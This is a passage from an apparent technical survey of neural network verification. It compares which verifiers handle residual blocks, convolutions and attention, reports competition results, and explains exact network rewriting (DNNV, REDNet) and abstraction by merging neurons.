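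Xu and colleagues used the hybrid to train image classifiers for provable robustness and compared them with classifiers trained using intervals alone. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, each pixel could vary by up to 8/255 of its full range. The verified error is the percentage of test images for which the method could not prove that the network gives the correct label under all such changes.

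| Network | Verified error, intervals only | Verified error, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 69.6% | 66.6% |
| WideResNet | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| ResNeXt | 70.4% | 68.3% |
| DenseNet | 69.6% | 67.6% |

WideResNet and ResNeXt are residual networks, and DenseNet passes each layer's output to many later layers. The hybrid reduced the verified error by two to three percentage points in every case. The plain convolutional network still had the lowest error, so branching did not help here. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels instead of ten, WideResNet did best, with a verified error of 84.1% compared with 87.3% for the plain network.

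Müller and colleagues handled residual blocks similarly in GPUPoly but kept the more precise backward passes for inner layers too. GPUPoly goes back through each branch separately and adds the coefficients, neuron by neuron, at the start of the block. The two sets of coefficients may cover areas of different sizes, so GPUPoly has to line them up before adding. In a block with two 3-by-3 convolutions and a stride of 1, for example, an output neuron depends on a 5-by-5 patch of x through f but on only one position through the skip connection.

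Müller and colleagues demonstrated GPUPoly's speed on 18-layer and 34-layer residual networks. They tested six residual networks in all, each on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, an earlier method that also combines intervals with a backward pass from the output.

| Network | Training | Correctly classified | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
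| ResNetTiny | Against attacks | 768 | 0 | 651 |
| ResNet18 | Against attacks | 823 | 0 | 648 |
| ResNetTiny | For provable robustness | 371 | 203 | 244 |
| SkipNet18 | For provable robustness | 321 | 114 | 260 |
| ResNet18 | For provable robustness | 372 | 138 | 268 |
| ResNet34 | For provable robustness | 356 | 126 | 229 |

The networks trained against attacks were tested with much smaller pixel changes, up to 1/500 of the full range instead of 8/255. Even so, CROWN-IBP proved robustness for none of the images, while GPUPoly proved it for about four in five of the correctly classified ones. Skip connections alone cannot explain CROWN-IBP's failures, because it also failed on every image for a normally trained convolutional network for handwritten digits, where GPUPoly succeeded on 8,885 of 9,901. Intervals lose too much precision on networks with many unstable neurons, with or without skip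 connections.

### Why support still lags

The available CROWN-IBP program did not accept residual networks, so Müller and colleagues had to write their own version for this comparison. Support for general graphs has since become available to tools built on auto_LiRPA, such as α,β-CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues list residual connections and general computation graphs among the structures α,β-CROWN handles.

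However, new verification methods often start with networks whose layers form a single chain. SecureCROWN, for example, accepts only fully connected ReLU networks. It splits every number into random-looking shares held by two parties, who exchange messages whenever they need to multiply or compare. Existing verifiers are designed for a single program that can see all the weights and inputs, so Song and colleagues had to redesign each step of bound propagation, and they started with the simplest network structure.

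Their paper describes residual connections as a possible extension. Supporting them would require ordinary program logic to follow skip connections and merge the bounds from several branches. The cryptography poses no obstacle, because each party can add its own shares without sending messages.

That logic would not be enough to verify a typical residual image network, which also contains convolutions. SecureCROWN would have to treat each convolution as a full matrix. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images, Song and colleagues estimate that a single matrix could be 65,536 by 65,536 and that the procedure would require the parties to exchange terabytes of data. The largest network they tested had ten layers of 200 neurons and took 151 to 201 seconds to verify, depending on the connection between the parties.

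## Which verifiers accept which layers

Any claim that a verifier cannot handle a layer needs a date, because developers add operations in new releases. The public version of a verifier also sometimes lacks features of the version used for a published result. "Support" is ambiguous too, since a tool may read a network and find counterexamples without being able to prove anything about it.

### Thirteen verifiers in 2021

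The 2021 survey by Shriver and colleagues paired 13 verifiers with 19 benchmarks on which the verifiers' developers had tested their own tools. Fourteen of the benchmarks contain convolutional networks, and three contain a residual network. Only 68 of 223 possible pairings worked unaided. The 223 exclude another 24 pairings in which the networks use activations, such as sigmoid or tanh, that the verifier cannot process.

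Most of the 155 failures had little to do with the verification algorithms. Shriver and colleagues got another 98 pairings to work by translating files, restating properties and rewriting networks without changing what they compute. Planet then worked on 16 benchmarks instead of 5, and nnenum, a verifier for ReLU networks, worked on 13 instead of 1.

File formats were a large part of the problem. Seven of the 13 tools could read part of the ONNX format, while the other six used four different formats between them. Neurify's developers had written the properties of their driving benchmark into the verifier's source code, and no other tool had run on that benchmark. Formats were an obstacle even for small networks, such as one benchmark's 80-neuron network for predicting whether two vehicles will collide. Planet reads this network in its original format, but Shriver and colleagues could not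 express it in ONNX because it applies max pooling to a flat list of numbers.

Tools that read ONNX supported different subsets of its operations. The survey counts 22 operations for ERAN (a toolkit containing DeepPoly and three related methods), 15 for nnenum, and 12 each for Marabou and VeriNet. These counts are a poor guide to whether a tool will accept a particular network, because one unsupported operation is enough for it to reject the network. Marabou and VeriNet have the same count, but only VeriNet could run on networks with sigmoid and tanh activations.

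By 2021, every tool except Reluplex accepted convolutions. Residual blocks were still a common reason for rejection, because only Planet and the four ERAN methods could process them.

### When the answer depends on the version

MIPVerify turns verification into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its developers tested it on two networks for CIFAR-10 images, one of them residual. Shriver and colleagues could not run it on that benchmark because the version publicly available in 2021 did not support residual connections.

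In 2019, Shriver, Xu and colleagues wrote in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* that DeepPoly could not handle residual blocks, but the 2021 survey lists it among the tools that can.

The benchmarks in the survey may explain why the two statements differ. DeepPoly's developers had tested it on 13 networks, all fully connected or convolutional. But the tests published for DeepZono in 2018 and RefinePoly in 2019, two other methods in the same toolkit, ERAN, each included a residual network. The earlier statement may have been right about DeepPoly as its developers had presented it, but wrong, or soon to be wrong, about what the ERAN software could do.

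Residual networks were also becoming a standard test. VNN-COMP (2021) had a category for residual CIFAR-10 networks, which α,β-CROWN won.

### Support from 2021 to 2026

The table below combines three kinds of evidence. The 2021 rows show what Shriver and colleagues could run, after translation where necessary, and include tools dating back to 2017. The 2025 rows use competition results and tool descriptions from Kaulen and colleagues. The 2026 rows use the developers' own descriptions, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

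| Tool | Year of evidence | Convolutions | Residual blocks | Other operations and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 2021 | No | No | ReLU only |
| Planet | 2021 | Yes | Yes | ReLU, max pooling |
| Neurify | 2021 | Yes, before any fully connected layer | No | ReLU only |
| MIPVerify, public version | 2021 | Yes | No | Every input must vary by the same amount |
| DeepPoly | 2021 | Yes | Yes | Sigmoid, tanh |
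| VeriNet | 2021 | Yes | No | Sigmoid, tanh |
| Marabou | 2021 | Yes | No | No sigmoid or tanh |
| α,β-CROWN | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Attention, sigmoid, trigonometric functions |
| PyRAT | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Attention, sigmoid, rounding down |
| NeuralSAT | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Attention |
| CORA | 2025 | Yes | Counterexamples only, on image networks | Sigmoid |
| nnenum | 2026 | Yes | Some | ReLU only |
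| Bright | 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned | ReLU only |

The "No" entries for Marabou and VeriNet describe the tools as of 2021 and may no longer be true. Neither tool entered the competition in 2025 or 2026, so we cannot use those years' results to update the entries.

### Residual networks in the 2025 competition

Competition results are better evidence than a list of features, because they show what a tool achieved within a time limit. Two of the 2025 benchmarks use residual image classifiers. The CIFAR-100 benchmark has two networks, each with eight residual blocks and 17 or 19 convolutional layers. TinyImageNet has one network with eight blocks and 17 convolutional layers. Each benchmark has 200 robustness questions, with a limit of 100 seconds each.

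In the next table, the first number in each cell is the number of properties the tool reported as proved, and the second is the number it refuted with a counterexample. VGG-16, the image classifier with 138 million parameters, has no residual blocks. A dash means Kaulen and colleagues list no result.

| Tool | CIFAR-100 (200) | TinyImageNet (200) | VGG-16 (18) | Vision transformers (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
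| α,β-CROWN | 100 + 29 | 137 + 38 | 17 + 1 | 125 + 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 87 + 25 | 116 + 37 | – | 67 + 0 |
| PyRAT | 61 + 25 | 68 + 35 | 13 + 1 | 83 + 0 |
| NNV | 190 + 0 (disputed) | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 | – |
| CORA | 0 + 10 | 0 + 5 | – | – |
| nnenum | – | – | 14 + 1 | – |

Three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT) clearly proved properties of both sets of residual networks. CORA found counterexamples but proved nothing. Finding a counterexample is much less demanding than proving a property, since the tool only has to run the network on promising inputs and check the outputs. The seventh entrant, SobolBox, works entirely by running the network and has no result on any of these four benchmarks.

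NNV's 190 proofs on CIFAR-100 cannot all be right. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200 properties, so at least 19 properties have both a claimed proof and a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, and they marked exactly 19 of NNV's results as incorrect when they allowed a tiny numerical tolerance in checking counterexamples.

The other 171 are doubtful too. NNV's developers say that one of their methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, but the report does not record where they used it. NNV also settled just one of 200 questions on TinyImageNet, whose network is very similar, and that is hard to reconcile with NNV having gained good support for residual blocks.

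The benchmark's designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, removed the images that the simpler method CROWN could already verify, so α,β-CROWN's 64.5% on CIFAR-100 is its success rate on the remaining, harder images. But the designers had also used CROWN in training these networks, which probably makes them easier to verify than ordinary residual classifiers of the same size.

VGG-16 is a plain chain of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, but its size makes it hard to verify. On a machine without a GPU, nnenum settled 15 of the 18 questions, one more than PyRAT, although it did not enter either residual image benchmark. Some of the 18 questions let only a single pixel vary, while others vary all 150,528 input values, so a high score does not mean a tool can handle large regions around any image.

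The best tool thus depends on the network. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* describes the leading algorithms as complementary and reports that, in the 2022 competition, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, each solved many fully connected instances that the other missed.

### Wider entry in 2026

In 2026 the number of tools in the competition rose from seven to 13, and more of them attempted complicated networks. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. VGG-16, the vision transformers and the object-detection benchmark YOLO fell below that threshold in 2025 but reached it in 2026. According to the developers' lists in Ladner and colleagues, ten tools entered CIFAR-100, nine entered VGG-16, eight entered the vision transformers and seven entered YOLO.

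A tool's entry in a benchmark does not show that it can verify the benchmark's networks. Bright's developers write that it supports fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, yet they entered it for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which both use residual networks. nnenum's developers added "some support for residual connections" in 2026 but did not enter it for either benchmark. It had already solved all 60 questions in LinearizeNN, a benchmark whose networks have a simple added skip connection, so its earlier limits depended on the kind of branch.

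Two newcomers show that broad support now takes much less work to build. One of them, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and then runs two bound propagation methods from the auto_LiRPA library. Because the library already handles general graphs, SuperSimple's developer could enter it in every benchmark without writing new rules for each layer, and it finished ninth.

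Vibecheck also entered every benchmark and finished second, behind α,β-CROWN. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Early verifiers often didn't support a layer because nobody had written the code for it, and this is quickly becoming less of an obstacle.

### Operations that remain difficult

Other operations are hard to verify for mathematical reasons, and vision transformers contain several of them. Their attention layers compute two sets of values from the image and multiply them to determine how strongly each part of the image influences the others. Only three of the seven tools in 2025 have a result on the transformer benchmark. The developers of the other four did not enter them in it, which suggests a lack of support but does not prove it.

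A product of two variables is harder to bound than a ReLU. Suppose x and y both lie in [0, 1]. The tightest linear bounds on xy are:

max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ xy ≤ min(x, y).

At x = y = 1/2, these bounds allow any value from 0 to 1/2, while the true product is 1/4. Halving both ranges reduces the largest error from 1/4 to 1/16, and further splits shrink it more but never to zero. An unstable ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split. The argument that a verifier must finish after finitely many splits therefore works for ReLU networks but not for attention.

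Layer normalisation, which transformers normally use, raises a similar problem. It subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, both of which depend on the input. In a layer with two values, the larger becomes 1 and the smaller becomes −1, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The values (1.01, 1) give about (1, −1), and (1, 1.01) give about (−1, 1), so a tiny change in the input can reverse the output. Batch normalisation avoids this because its average and standard deviation are fixed after training, which makes it an affine map.

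Other functions also limit which verifiers can be used. One benchmark predicts power flows in an electricity grid and includes sines, cosines and squares. Four tools have results on it, but one of them, SobolBox, bases its "proofs" on sampling, so they are not sound. Another benchmark recognises traffic signs with networks that round many of their values to 1 or −1. In 2025 only α,β-CROWN scored on it, by finding counterexamples to 43 of the 45 properties. At most two of the properties can be true, so the benchmark barely tests whether tools can prove properties of such networks.

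An operation sometimes has to be built into the network because the property format can't express it. VNN-LIB, the competition's property format, originally had no trigonometric functions, so the electricity benchmark adds layers that compute how far each prediction violates the laws of power flow. The prediction network contains only affine layers and ReLUs, but a tool limited to those has to reject the combined network.

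Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the format on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list, on 14 December 2025. It allows non-linear expressions and properties that involve several networks, or several runs of one network. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the 2026 main track was available in the new format, and that tools used the old one when they encountered something they did not recognize. The new format lets a user move a sine from the network to the property, but the verifier still has to bound it.

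### Benchmark networks are simplified too

A benchmark named after a well-known architecture may use much simpler networks. To make verification feasible, the transformer benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers, three attention heads in each layer, and batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN's 125 proofs on this benchmark show that it can handle small attention layers, but not whether it can handle layer normalisation.

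The YOLO benchmark is based on YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in images and draws boxes around them. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark's designers replaced the backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. The new version takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and a proof about it does not apply to the full YOLOv2 network. The property to be proved is also fairly weak. It requires only that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence after the image changes.

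For NN4Sys, a set of networks used inside computer systems, the designers changed the structure more radically. One application is a learned index, which predicts where a database stores a record. The original index uses a tree of networks, and the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers handle this switching poorly or not at all, so the designers trained one larger network to replace the tree. The larger network is only similar to the tree, so a proof that limits the network's error does not apply to the tree.

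One flight-control benchmark instead replaces part of the physical model with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the motion of a quadrotor drone. This removes the trigonometric functions from the problem. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions, and no other tool scored. Its stability proofs are about the approximate model, and applying them to the exact equations would require a proven bound on the approximation error.

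A benchmark designer can change a network's structure without changing its function, as one did for two-level lattice networks. These networks compute several linear functions, take the smallest value in each of several chosen groups, and then take the largest of those minimums. Their natural form has many parallel paths, which many tools cannot read, so the designer stacked the paths into one fully connected network, with zero weights wherever two paths should not interact.

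Proofs about the stacked network therefore also hold for the original, but the stacked network is larger. If k separate paths each have a layer with an N-by-N weight matrix, the paths have kN² weights in total, but the stacked matrix has k²N² entries. With 64 paths, only one entry in 64 can be non-zero. The largest networks in this benchmark take only two numbers as input but have 67 million parameters. Five of the seven tools still settled all 32 questions in 2025.

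## Rewriting a network without changing what it computes

Exact rewriting changes a network's structure but keeps its output identical on every input that the property covers. A proof or counterexample for the rewritten network therefore also holds for the original. Some rewritings are valid for every input, while others are valid only inside one input region, so a user has to repeat them for each new region.

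### Merging affine steps

Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer's output. After training, it uses a stored mean μ and variance σ², two learned numbers γ and β, and a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero:

BN(z) = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

If the preceding convolution computes z = Wx + b, substitution gives a single convolution W′x + b′, where

s = γ/√(σ² + ε), W′ = sW and b′ = s(b − μ) + β.

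Suppose z = 2x + 1, μ = 3, √(σ² + ε) = 2, γ = 6 and β = 1. Then s = 6/2 = 3, and the two steps together compute 6x − 5. At x = 2, the convolution gives 5, normalisation turns that into 7, and the merged formula also gives 7.

DNNV, a framework that Shriver and colleagues built so that existing verifiers could run on more networks and properties, automatically folds batch normalisation into a suitable layer before it. This allowed Neurify and Marabou, which did not support batch normalisation, to run on networks that use it. If there is no suitable layer before the normalisation, DNNV turns the normalisation into a separate convolution.

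DNNV can sometimes merge that convolution into the next one, but only if neither uses zero padding. Suppose the normalisation adds 1 to every pixel and the next convolution sums two neighbouring pixels. Inside the image the result is x₁ + x₂ + 2, so the merged layer needs a bias of 2. At the edge, one of the two values is a padded zero that the normalisation never changed. The correct result there is x₁ + 1, but the merged layer would give x₁ + 2.

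DNNV's other rules are simpler. One merges two fully connected layers with no activation between them, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). DNNV also joins a matrix multiplication to the addition that follows it, moves separate padding operations into the next layer's settings, and deletes operations that do nothing, such as flattening a list that is already flat. It moves activations ahead of reshaping steps, which makes patterns of layers easier to recognise. DNNV's later documentation page, *DNN Simplification*, adds rules for transposes and for a sequence of five operations that together only flatten an array.

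### Max pooling as ReLUs

The larger of two numbers is

max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y.

If x is larger, the ReLU outputs x − y, and adding y gives x. Otherwise the ReLU outputs zero and y remains. The formula is awkward for verifiers that need a chain of layers, because y has to bypass the ReLU, and that creates a small skip connection. DNNV has an optional rule that sends y through the ReLU layer too:

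max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).

The maximum of two numbers can be written as max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), where the last two terms always add up to y. For a pooling window of n values, DNNV takes the maximum of each pair, then pairs the results and repeats until one value remains. This takes about 2 log₂ n convolutions, each followed by a ReLU layer, so a 2-by-2 window needs four. A single layer of ReLUs between two affine layers can't compute the maximum of more than two numbers, so larger windows need more than one ReLU layer.

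The verifier PyRAT accepts branches and uses the shorter formula. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), this makes the convolution a third smaller and avoids unnecessary approximation. PyRAT can represent sets of values as zonotopes, in which each value is a linear expression in shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If y lies in [−1, 1], this method replaces ReLU(y) with y/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4 and ReLU(−y) with −y/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4. Subtracting the second from the first gives y ± 1/2, although the true result is exactly y.

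So a verifier can compute different bounds for two networks that compute the same function. Its proofs are valid for both, but it may find fewer for the longer form. This loss disappears when the pooling comes straight after a ReLU, because y is then never negative and both extra neurons are stable.

### Restating the property

If a verifier accepts a network but not the property, DNNV can move part of the property into the network. Shriver and colleagues give the example of a clothing classifier that must not score "pullover" lower than "sneaker" whenever it labels an image "coat".

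DNNV first describes a counterexample as a list of linear inequalities: "coat" scores at least as high as every other label, and "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker". It then adds a layer with one ReLU neuron per inequality. Each neuron outputs zero if its inequality holds, and otherwise the amount by which the inequality fails. A final layer has two outputs, the sum of these neurons and a constant zero. The sum is zero only for a counterexample, so the property is true if the sum stays above zero over the whole region. Many verifiers can check this kind of comparison between two outputs.

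Some properties can fail in several ways, and DNNV creates a separate problem for each. The verifier must prove them all to prove the original property. *Increasing the Applicability of Verification Tools for Neural Networks* (Shriver, 2022) extends this approach to models of a network's environment.

An added layer can also tighten the bounds. In an example from the PyRAT paper, the property is y₀ ≤ y₁, and the verifier has found y₀ = 3e₀ + 2e₁ − 2 and y₁ = e₀ + 2e₁, with e₀ and e₁ between −1 and 1. The separate ranges, [−7, 3] for y₀ and [−3, 3] for y₁, overlap, so they don't prove the property. PyRAT adds a layer that computes y₀ − y₁ = 2e₀ − 2, which lies in [−4, 0], so the property holds.

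DNNV's network simplification, property reduction and file translation together raised the number of verifier and benchmark pairs that worked from 68 to 166 out of 223. Shriver and colleagues don't report how much each part contributed, so the increase can't be attributed to network simplification alone. None of DNNV's rules removes a skip connection around a ReLU, so verifiers that rejected residual networks still rejected them.

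### Turning a residual block into a chain

If f is affine, the skip connection is easy to remove because x + Wx = (I + W)x, where I is the identity matrix. Ordinary residual blocks have a ReLU inside f, which greatly affects what the network can learn. *RMNet* (Meng, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) compared 133-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels. Ordinary residual blocks reached 79.57% accuracy, while a design whose branches all merge into single convolutions reached 41.38%.

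To turn an ordinary block into a chain, a rewriting has to carry x through the ReLU layer unchanged. There are two ways to do this:

- x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for every x
- x = ReLU(x + B) − B, for every x that is at least −B

Take the block x + f(x) with f(x) = −2 ReLU(x − 1), and suppose the property restricts x to [−2, 3]. With the formula that works for every x, the first affine layer computes x − 1, x and −x. After the ReLUs, the next layer multiplies the three results by −2, 1 and −1 and adds them. With the shifted formula and B = 2, the first layer computes only x − 1 and x + 2. After the ReLUs, the next layer multiplies the two results by −2 and 1, adds them and subtracts 2.

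| x | Original block | Using ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | Using ReLU(x + 2) − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | −4 + 3 − 0 = −1 | −4 + 5 − 2 = −1 |
| −2 | −2 − 0 = −2 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |
| −5 | −5 − 0 = −5 | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |

The shifted version is wrong at x = −5, but this doesn't affect a proof about [−2, 3]. It is also easier to verify in that region, because x + 2 is never negative there and its neuron is therefore stable. The other version uses x and −x, which both change sign in the region and add two unstable neurons. However, the shifted version needs a proven lower bound on x, because if B is too small, the rewritten network will be wrong on some inputs inside the region.

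When f contains several ReLU layers, the shifted copy of x passes through all of them unchanged, and the last affine layer subtracts B.

Standard residual networks apply a ReLU after each addition, so the input to the next block is never negative and B = 0 works for all inputs. Meng and colleagues use this to convert trained residual networks into chains, although they want to make the networks faster and smaller rather than verify them. They add a kernel to the first convolution for each input channel. This kernel has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it copies the channel. If batch normalisation follows, they set γ = √(σ² + ε) and β = μ for the copies, which leaves them unchanged. The last convolution adds each copy to the matching output channel.

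If the block has the same number of channels throughout, both of its convolutions double in size, although nearly all the new weights are zero. In MobileNetV2, another image network, the input to a block can be negative, so Meng and colleagues replace the ReLU on the copied channels with PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by an adjustable slope. Setting the slope to 1 makes the rewrite exact for every input, but a verifier that accepts only ReLU would reject the rewritten network.

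### How REDNet shrinks a network for one region

Zhong and colleagues combine the shifted formula with the removal of stable neurons in a program called REDNet. It turns a network into a smaller, fully connected chain in three steps:

1. **Encode the layers.** REDNet writes each affine layer as a sum of matrix multiplications, one for every layer that feeds it. Adding the layers X and Y becomes I·X + I·Y. A convolution becomes a matrix with many zeros.
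2. **Build the chain.** REDNet starts from the last sum in the network. It multiplies out consecutive matrices and adds matrices that act on the same layer. If the sum still has several inputs, REDNet puts them through one shared ReLU layer and uses the shift B for any value that the ReLU must not change. It then repeats this with the next sum back. Each round leaves fewer ReLU layers before the last sum, so the process ends.
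3. **Remove stable neurons.** REDNet uses the bound propagation method CROWN to find neurons that are stable over the whole region. It deletes those that always output zero and merges those that always act as the identity.

Removing stable neurons is an older idea. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues, 2019) used existing verifiers to shrink networks. *Network Simplification* (Lahav and Katz) replaced always-inactive neurons with zero and always-active neurons with the identity.

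REDNet merges the active neurons because deleting them would connect the previous layer directly to the next one, creating a new skip connection. If k active neurons feed a layer of n neurons, their combined effect is n affine functions of the previous layer. REDNet can therefore replace them with n neurons, shifted so that they never go negative. This reduces the number of neurons only if k is larger than n. REDNet starts with the last hidden layer, where n is the number of network outputs, often ten, and works backwards.

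Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1. It has five hidden neurons, here labelled a to e.

| Neuron | Value before the ReLU | Range | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −x₁ − x₂ − 2 | [−4, 0] | Always zero |
| b | x₁ + x₂ + 3 | [1, 5] | Identity |
| c | x₁ − x₂ + 2 | [0, 4] | Identity |
| d | x₁ + x₂ + 2 | [0, 4] | Identity |
| e | −x₁ + x₂ | [−2, 2] | Unstable |

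If the letters stand for the values after the ReLUs, the outputs are y₁ = a − b + c + d − e and y₂ = a + b + c + d + e. Replacing the four stable neurons with their linear forms gives

y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − e and y₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 + e.

The expression 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 is always positive in the region, so it passes through a ReLU unchanged. But x₁ − x₂ + 1 can fall to −1, so REDNet adds 1 before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards:

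y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2) − 1 − e and y₂ = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ + 7) + e.

The reduced network has three hidden neurons instead of five. At the input (1, −1), both networks output (3, 9). At (−2, −2), which is outside the region, the original outputs (4, 4) and the reduced network outputs (1, 0).

A reduced network is therefore valid only for its own region and smaller regions inside it. A robustness property usually covers the area around one image, so verifying robustness for 30 images takes 30 reduced networks. Branch and bound can use the same reduced network for every case of one property, because splitting never adds inputs. But REDNet must not take its list of stable neurons from a split, because a neuron that is stable in one half may be unstable over the whole region.

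### What the reduction gains

Zhong and colleagues tested REDNet on 12 image classifiers (one fully connected, five convolutional and six residual), using 24 to 37 robustness properties for each and 359 in total. They left out properties already known to be false, so the tests measure only how well the tools find proofs. The table shows five of the networks, with average times for the properties that α,β-CROWN settled both before and after reduction.

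| Network | ReLU neurons before | After (average) | Reduction | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M_256x6, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 | 1.5× | 100.5 s | 89.8 s |
| C_Resnet4b, residual | 14,436 | 7,607 | 1.9× | 39.3 s | 30.8 s |
| C_ConvBig, convolutional | 62,464 | 6,495 | 9.6× | 26.9 s | 20.0 s |
| M_SkipNet, residual | 71,650 | 7,019 | 10.2× | 38.7 s | 22.4 s |
| C_100_Large, residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 39.8× | 14.3 s | 5.7 s |

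Across all 12 networks, the reduced versions had on average 10.6 times fewer neurons, but five of the networks shrank by less than a factor of three. The four networks trained at least partly for provable robustness shrank by factors of 10 to 40, which is consistent with their having few unstable neurons. The reduction also depends on the size of the region, because smaller pixel changes leave more neurons stable.

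α,β-CROWN ran 1.52 times as fast on average and proved 346 properties instead of 335, with a limit of 300 seconds each. The speed-up is much smaller than the reduction in size because REDNet removes only stable neurons, which were already easy, and leaves all the unstable ones.

Reduction helped PRIMA more. PRIMA is an incomplete verifier that bounds several ReLUs together, and part of its work grows with the cube of the layer width. It proved 98 properties on the reduced networks, compared with 61 on the originals. On the two CIFAR-100 networks it had timed out on all 48 properties, and after reduction it proved 21 of them. On C_ConvBig its average time rose from 228 to 282 seconds, but it proved 14 properties instead of 5. PRIMA stops working on an image as soon as it fails to rule out one wrong label, so ruling out more labels can take longer.

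PRIMA crashed on the original M_SkipNet because it did not support the network's structure. Rewriting the network into a reduced version let PRIMA run, but it proved only 1 of 31 properties and returned "unknown" for the other 30. α,β-CROWN proved 29 of the 31 on the same reduced network, so most of the properties PRIMA left unknown are true, and its bounds were too loose to prove them.

VeriNet's results show a larger benefit from wider support. Zhong and colleagues tested VeriNet on eight networks, and the number of proofs rose from 81 to 102. Eighteen of the 21 additional proofs were for two convolutional networks that VeriNet could not process in their original form.

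They also tried Debona, Venus, nnenum and PeregriNN, which have narrower support. They used only one property per network, to see whether each tool could run at all. Venus could not process either version of M_SkipNet because it does not accept networks that end in a ReLU layer.

### Where exact rewriting falls short

REDNet converts convolutions into fully connected layers before it removes any neurons. A verifier with fast code for convolutions may therefore lose some of the time it saves by having fewer neurons. The largest network in the tests takes images of only 32 by 32 pixels. For DAVE-2, REDNet would start with a first-layer matrix of 1.66 billion entries, unless it stored only the non-zero ones.

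REDNet also can't represent layers that multiply two variable quantities, such as the attention layers in transformers. The proof that the two networks are equal assumes exact real-number arithmetic, so rounding can make their outputs differ slightly.

The rewriting program may also contain bugs, in which case the network it produces may not be equal to the original at all. *OODTE* (2025) reports tests on 130 models of the ONNX Optimizer, which fuses and removes operations much as DNNV does. The optimizer changed the accuracy of 34 models, and in 12 cases it crashed or produced an invalid model. The paper traces these problems to 15 bugs, 14 of them previously unreported. Mistakes can also arise earlier, when a network is converted to ONNX, a step that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes as still largely manual and unverified.

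Comparing the two networks on random inputs catches some of these errors, but not all. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) examined 6,988 AI-written programs for graphics processors that had passed tests against a reference. Their tool checks one output position for all inputs, instead of all positions for one input, and it found that 600 of the programs were wrong. A neural network verifier could in principle prove that the two networks agree over a region of inputs, but it would have to support the original network, and users often rewrite a network because the verifier doesn't support it.

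## Simplifying so that a proof still covers the original

Exact rewriting keeps a network's unstable neurons. Removing some of them usually changes the output, but a proof can still carry over to the original network if the output changes in only one direction.

### Why one direction is enough

Suppose the property says that a network's single output N(x) must not exceed a limit c anywhere in the input region. The user builds a smaller network A, called the abstract network, whose output is never below the original's. The transfer argument takes two lines:

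1. The verifier proves that A(x) ≤ c for every x in the region.
2. By construction N(x) ≤ A(x) for every x in the region, so N(x) ≤ c.

A violation may not carry over to the original network. If A(x) > c for some input x, N(x) may or may not exceed c. The user can check by running the original network on x. If N(x) ≤ c, the counterexample is spurious.

Few properties are stated as an upper limit on one output, but Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) note in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* that adding a few neurons can put many others in this form, much as DNNV does when it restates a property. The DAVE-2 steering property has an upper and a lower limit, and an abstract network that overestimates the angle can prove only the upper limit. To cover both, a user would need either a second abstract network for the negated angle or extra neurons that measure how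 far the angle goes beyond either limit.

### Merging two neurons into one

Elboher and colleagues build the abstract network by merging neurons. They first sort the hidden neurons into increasing ones, which raise the output when their values rise, and decreasing ones, which raise it when their values fall.

Many neurons can push the output both up and down, because they feed several later neurons with different effects. The method works backwards from the output and replaces each such neuron with copies that compute the same value. Each copy keeps only the outgoing connections that push the output in one direction. The method also separates positive from negative outgoing weights, so one neuron can become up to four. This step doesn't change the network's output, but it makes the network larger before any merging starts.

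The method can then merge two neurons if they are in the same layer and class. For two increasing neurons, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each incoming connection and the sum of the two weights on each outgoing connection. Its value is at least as high as either original value, so the output cannot fall. For two decreasing neurons, the merged neuron takes the smaller incoming weights instead.

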